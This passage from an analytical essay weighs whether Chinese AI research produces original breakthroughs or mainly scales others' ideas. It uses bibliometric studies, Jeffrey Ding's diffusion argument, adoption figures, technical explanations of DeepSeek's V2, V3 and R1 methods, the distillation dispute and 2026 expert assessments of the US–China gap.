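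The studies also measure different things. Chinese researchers could try unusual combinations as often as Americans do and still start fewer trends, if fewer of those combinations catch on. Lockhart and colleagues found that Chinese researchers wrote more than their share of papers whose combinations became rarer after publication, which hints at this pattern. Taking many risks and often failing does not fit well with the complaint that China's scientists only follow.

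The two teams that measured disruption disagree more directly. Lockhart and colleagues found that Chinese papers were becoming less likely to rank among the most disruptive, while Deng and colleagues found China's scores rising. Their formulas can give different scores for the same paper. Suppose a paper has two references and ten later papers cite it. Five of them also cite the first reference, the other five also cite the second, and nobody else cites either. All ten cite the paper and at least one of its references, so the standard index gives a score of −1. The link-by-link version scores each reference separately, and only half of the later papers cite each one, so the score is 0. For this reason, papers with long reference lists will tend to score lower on the standard index.

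None of these studies can settle whether China could have produced ChatGPT. The leading AI companies publish little of their best work, and Hung cites research showing that deep-learning specialists are among the academics most likely to leave for technology companies. Part of the American decline in AI papers may therefore reflect researchers moving to laboratories that do not publish. Measures based on papers can also miss advances in products, and the fine-tuning that produced ChatGPT might barely register as a new combination of journals or keywords. National averages are also weak evidence about the rare breakthroughs the critics mean, since even the top 1% of 26 million papers is 260,000 papers.

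### Is China good at 1 to N?

Jeffrey Ding thinks the slogan has China's strengths almost backwards. He distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce things new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through an economy. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Ding (2023), in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into these two groups and averaged each country's world rank:

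| Average world rank (lower is better) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

Ding thinks diffusion matters more for a technology like AI, which has uses in almost every industry. His *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024) argues that the United States rose economically between 1870 and 1914 more by spreading machine tools across its industries than by inventing the most important new products. He contrasts this with the Soviet Union, which by 1970 spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. His *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) describes a comparison across nine fields of technology that ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them.

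Ding also cites cloud computing, which companies often need in order to use AI. More than 85% of American firms used it in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. He also cites an index of access to digital technology and its use, on which China ranked 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. Ding grants that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very quickly, but he considers them exceptions, whereas Huang Ping treats high-speed rail as typical.

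Ding's rankings are weaker evidence against the first half of the slogan. His innovation score draws on indicators such as research spending by the largest companies and the quality of the top universities, and a country could do well on both with well-funded research that follows other countries' work. One of his diffusion indicators counts universities with at least one researcher who has published at a leading AI conference, and finds 159 in the United States and 29 in China. This is a poor measure of how many engineers each country trains, since one university may be many times the size of another.

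A bigger problem is that most of these figures predate ChatGPT. China had more than 700 million generative AI users by the end of June 2026, over half its population, according to a China Internet Network Information Center report covered in *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Wang (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, makes clear that the total is an estimate. Use of AI assistants and office tools had more than doubled in a year.

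Microsoft's estimate is far lower. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) puts it at 15.4% of working-age adults in China, or roughly 150 million people, compared with 26.3% in the United States. Timing explains some of the difference, since adoption was rising everywhere, and the American figure had reached 31.3% by early 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). But timing can't explain a fourfold gap between the two estimates for China. Microsoft starts from activity on Windows computers and adjusts for other devices, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that its coverage of parts of China is limited. The Chinese total is probably more accurate for China, but comparing it with Microsoft's American figure doesn't show that China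 is ahead.

Ding's argument is about production, and he already accepts that China is good at spreading consumer technology, so even 700 million users would not refute him. In the Chinese report, 76% of users said they asked AI questions, while 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) gives a more relevant figure, putting AI adoption among larger manufacturers at over 30%. That is substantial, although a company might count as an adopter if it uses AI only in one camera that checks for defects. The figure also leaves out small firms, where Ding found some of the weakest adoption. In 2020, fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese companies had begun using data-based predictions to improve how they worked.

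## DeepSeek's models as a test of the critique

DeepSeek set out to do the original work that Liang Wenfeng thought Chinese companies avoided. Its three best-known models are V2 (May 2024), V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). The company described its methods in detail, so outsiders can check which parts of each model were new and which built on earlier work.

### V2 and the memory problem

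DeepSeek's models, like those behind ChatGPT, are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before producing a new token, it calculates how relevant each earlier token is, a process called attention. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, used to calculate relevance, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. It does this in many parallel units, called heads, in every layer of the network, so the keys and values for a long text take up a lot of memory.

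V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed record instead. The model multiplies its internal representation of a token, *h*, by a matrix to get a much shorter list, *c*. When it needs the keys and values for all the heads, it recovers them from *c* with two more matrices:

*c* = *W*₁*h*, keys = *W*₂*c*, values = *W*₃*c*

The model learns all three matrices during training, so it also learns which information it can safely discard. It stores one other short list, shared by all the heads, to record the token's position.

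The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the settings for V3, which uses the same method. V3 has 128 heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers, so standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention stores 512 for the compressed record and 64 for position, or 576 in total, about 1.8% as many. Over V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens needs about 9 gigabytes, compared with 512 gigabytes for standard attention. A single high-end chip of the time had 80 gigabytes of memory.

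Other published savings look smaller because they use other baselines. The *Waves* interview that ChinaTalk translated put V2's memory use at 5–13% of standard attention's. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, compares whole models. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, which is 21% of the 327 needed by Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 14% of the 516 needed by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both rivals already saved memory with an older method, in which groups of heads share keys and values. Llama 3 70B also uses that method, and its settings in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) work out at 2,048 numbers per token and layer. V2's 576 is 28% of that. This comparison is the fairest measure of what V2 added to existing practice, and the saving is still large.

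A young researcher had the idea after summarising how attention methods had evolved. Zhao and colleagues likewise credit the older methods with "significant inspiration". The idea was therefore a new way to pursue the familiar aim of saving memory, though the memory needed still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

V2's low running costs let DeepSeek charge 1 yuan per million tokens, which *Waves* estimated was about one-seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek still made a small profit at that price. Its Chinese competitors ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices in response.

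### V3 and the $5.6 million figure

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks each, called experts. The model uses the eight that best match the token, and one more expert that processes every token. Google researchers had already built models with experts, but DeepSeek made the experts smaller and added the shared one. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training computation at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

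Such models work badly if a few experts receive most of the tokens. Engineers usually prevented this by penalising imbalance during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly adjusted each expert's score when choosing among them, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5, although a general knowledge score fell from 68.3 to 67.2. The invention looks more modest in light of another experiment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, in which small models did just as well with a penalty applied to a whole batch of texts at once as with the new method.

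The team was also the first to show that a model of this size can be trained with eight-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual sixteen-bit ones. These are substantial engineering advances, but the team describes V3's basic architecture as "still within the Transformer" framework.

V3 became famous for costing $5.576 million to train. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers training the final design once. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the 2,048 chips. The missing experiments matter most here, because they are how a company finds out whether a new idea works, but the cost of that earlier work is unknown.

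### R1 and the model that came before it

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had announced its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) that it had trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the results kept improving with more training and more time to think. It did not explain the algorithm, and it hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. DeepSeek therefore knew that reinforcement learning could produce such a model but had to work out how.

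Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek's method in the journal *Nature*, in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from V3's base model and skipped the usual stage of learning from human-written examples. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required layout, but did not judge the reasoning. The method then compared each answer's reward, *r*, with those of the other answers in its group:

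score = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

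The standard method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. Group scoring doesn't need this second model. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that the standard method does almost as well when carefully tuned, so group scoring's main advantages are lower cost and simplicity. DeepSeek's researchers had published group scoring in February 2024, before o1 came out, which makes it hard to call the method a copy of OpenAI's.

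R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. OpenAI's o1 had averaged 74% on the same exam. Some sources, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give a lower figure for R1-Zero, 71.0%, which comes from the first version of DeepSeek's paper. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed much of this in R1 by adding several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the exam.

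DeepSeek had shown publicly that a model can learn to check and revise its own reasoning when training checks only the final answer. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that R1-Zero's base model had already seen a large amount of worked reasoning in its mathematical and programming data, so it could produce plausible attempts for the training to select from.

### The distillation dispute

American companies have questioned where some of that ability came from. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing the same with its Claude models.

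In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek said it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have gained knowledge from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added any such material in the final phase of that training. The paper says the examples used in later stages came largely from DeepSeek's own models, and that human annotators revised or checked some of them.

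Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek has published the data that would settle the matter. If the accusation is true, distillation could explain some of the models' ability, and DeepSeek would owe more to American companies than it admits. Distillation doesn't explain latent attention well, because engineers can't learn how to design a new architecture from a chatbot's answers. Copying o1's reasoning would also have been difficult, since OpenAI hid it. The allegation therefore casts more doubt on how DeepSeek got its results so cheaply than on whether its methods were new.

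### Holding ChatGPT to the same standard

V2 is the best evidence against the critique. Its team included no returnees from overseas, and Liang Wenfeng described his staff as mostly new graduates, late-stage doctoral students and people a few years out of university. China's own universities had evidently trained people who could change a central part of the transformer. Outside DeepSeek, Andrew Carr, formerly of OpenAI, applied V2's training setup to his own models, and by 2026 *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* listed latent attention alongside the two older ways of shrinking the store of keys and values. However, American AI papers as a whole still led on prescience scores.

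Defenders of the critique can reply that the transformer came from Google and that OpenAI was first to show what reasoning models could do. DeepSeek then made both cheaper and published the details, which is very close to what "1 to N" means. This reply is strong for R1. But if a product built on another company's architecture can't be "0 to 1", then ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on Google's transformer, doesn't qualify either.

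| Model | What was new | What it built on | Had anyone shown it could work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Much better conversation through new training methods | Google's transformer and OpenAI's earlier models | Chatbots existed, but none as capable |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Compressed keys and values | The transformer and earlier memory-saving methods | Not by this method |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Balancing experts without relying on a penalty; eight-bit training at this scale | V2 and earlier models with experts | Yes, at higher cost |
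| DeepSeek-R1 | A published way to train reasoning by checking answers | V3 and earlier reinforcement learning | Yes, o1, but OpenAI kept the method secret |

Every invention builds on earlier work, so a fairer test of 0 to 1 is whether a working example already existed. By that test, latent attention is a small case of 0 to 1, while R1 is 1 to N as a product, even though DeepSeek had to find its own method.

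A stricter critic could count only paradigms, meaning general approaches that the rest of the field adopts. The transformer and reasoning models would qualify, but nothing by DeepSeek would. Most American companies would also fail this test, including Meta, whose Llama models are transformers too. The gap would then be between a couple of exceptional laboratories and everyone else, much as Ding Lei suggested when he called OpenAI a rare species.

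### The verdicts of January 2026

Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis applied this higher standard in January 2026, when he told CNBC that Chinese models might be only months behind but that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could invent something beyond the frontier. Google looks good by this standard because it invented the transformer, but several leading Chinese researchers said similar things that month.

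They were speaking at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* is an abridged translation of the event. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said that once something has been proved possible, Chinese teams can usually work it out within months. He thought China might still lack enough people willing to "break new paradigms or take very risky bets". His examples of neglected problems were long-term memory and continual learning, where nobody knows whether a solution exists.

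Yao did not treat this as a fixed national trait. He said Chinese companies had started in 2023, a year after OpenAI, and that American laboratories may differ more from one another than from Chinese ones. He also thought there was a "quite high" chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years.

Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put that chance at 20% and called even this very optimistic. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He also said American companies use a huge amount of theirs for next-generation research, whereas his team needed most of its own to meet delivery commitments. These differences multiply: if an American company had ten times the computing power of a Chinese company and used half of it for research, while the Chinese company used a tenth, the American company would have 50 times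 as much for research. Lin added that scarcity forces people to make algorithms and hardware work well together, which fits DeepSeek's record of inventing ways to save memory and computation.

Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, was gloomier about the present. He said the success of China's open models might have led people to think China had overtaken America, when the gap "might still be widening" because American companies keep most of their models closed. Zhipu had recently gone public, which gave him a reason to sound more confident. But the panel's moderator ended by asking for more capital and computing power, and a warning about falling behind supports that request.

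Yao's and Lin Junyang's explanations are hard to tell apart, because a company short of chips has good reason to avoid experiments that will probably fail. But if Chinese companies get plenty of chips and still choose safe problems, that would favor Yao's explanation over Lin's.

### How far behind in late 2026

Estimates of the gap vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap was about 3% by October.

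Models with similar overall scores can still differ widely in difficult skills. In July, analysts thought that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, could narrow the gap to within "weeks", the South China Morning Post reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Four days later, the newspaper covered a British and American study of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

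The lag could also grow again. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that it might reach nine months as Chinese companies face export controls, still-maturing domestic chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. That would still be much less than the two years Zhou Hongyi estimated in 2023. But Liang Wenfeng's objection to following applies however short the lag is.

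Kimi Linear, an architecture that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, presented at AGI-Next, may be the best candidate for 0 to 1 among later Chinese results. In standard "full" attention, the computation grows with the square of the text's length, because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. Kimi Linear uses a form of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to length. Yang said it was the first such design to outperform full attention on long tasks, and that it ran 6 to 10 times faster. Researchers elsewhere had already worked on linear-time designs, including Mamba-2, which Zhao and colleagues mention. But if none of those designs had outperformed full attention on long tasks, Kimi Linear fits the definition of 0 to 1 better than R1 does.

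The delivery company Meituan achieved another first in June 2026 when it released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). This advanced independence from foreign suppliers more than it advanced ideas about AI.

Gul argues that China's strength is that it has dozens of companies making competitive models, while only three largely compete at the American frontier. If invention works like Justin Yifu Lin's random draws, having so many companies should improve China's odds of a breakthrough. The advantage shrinks if the companies all try the same things, and Yao complained that they prefer problems someone has already shown to be solvable.
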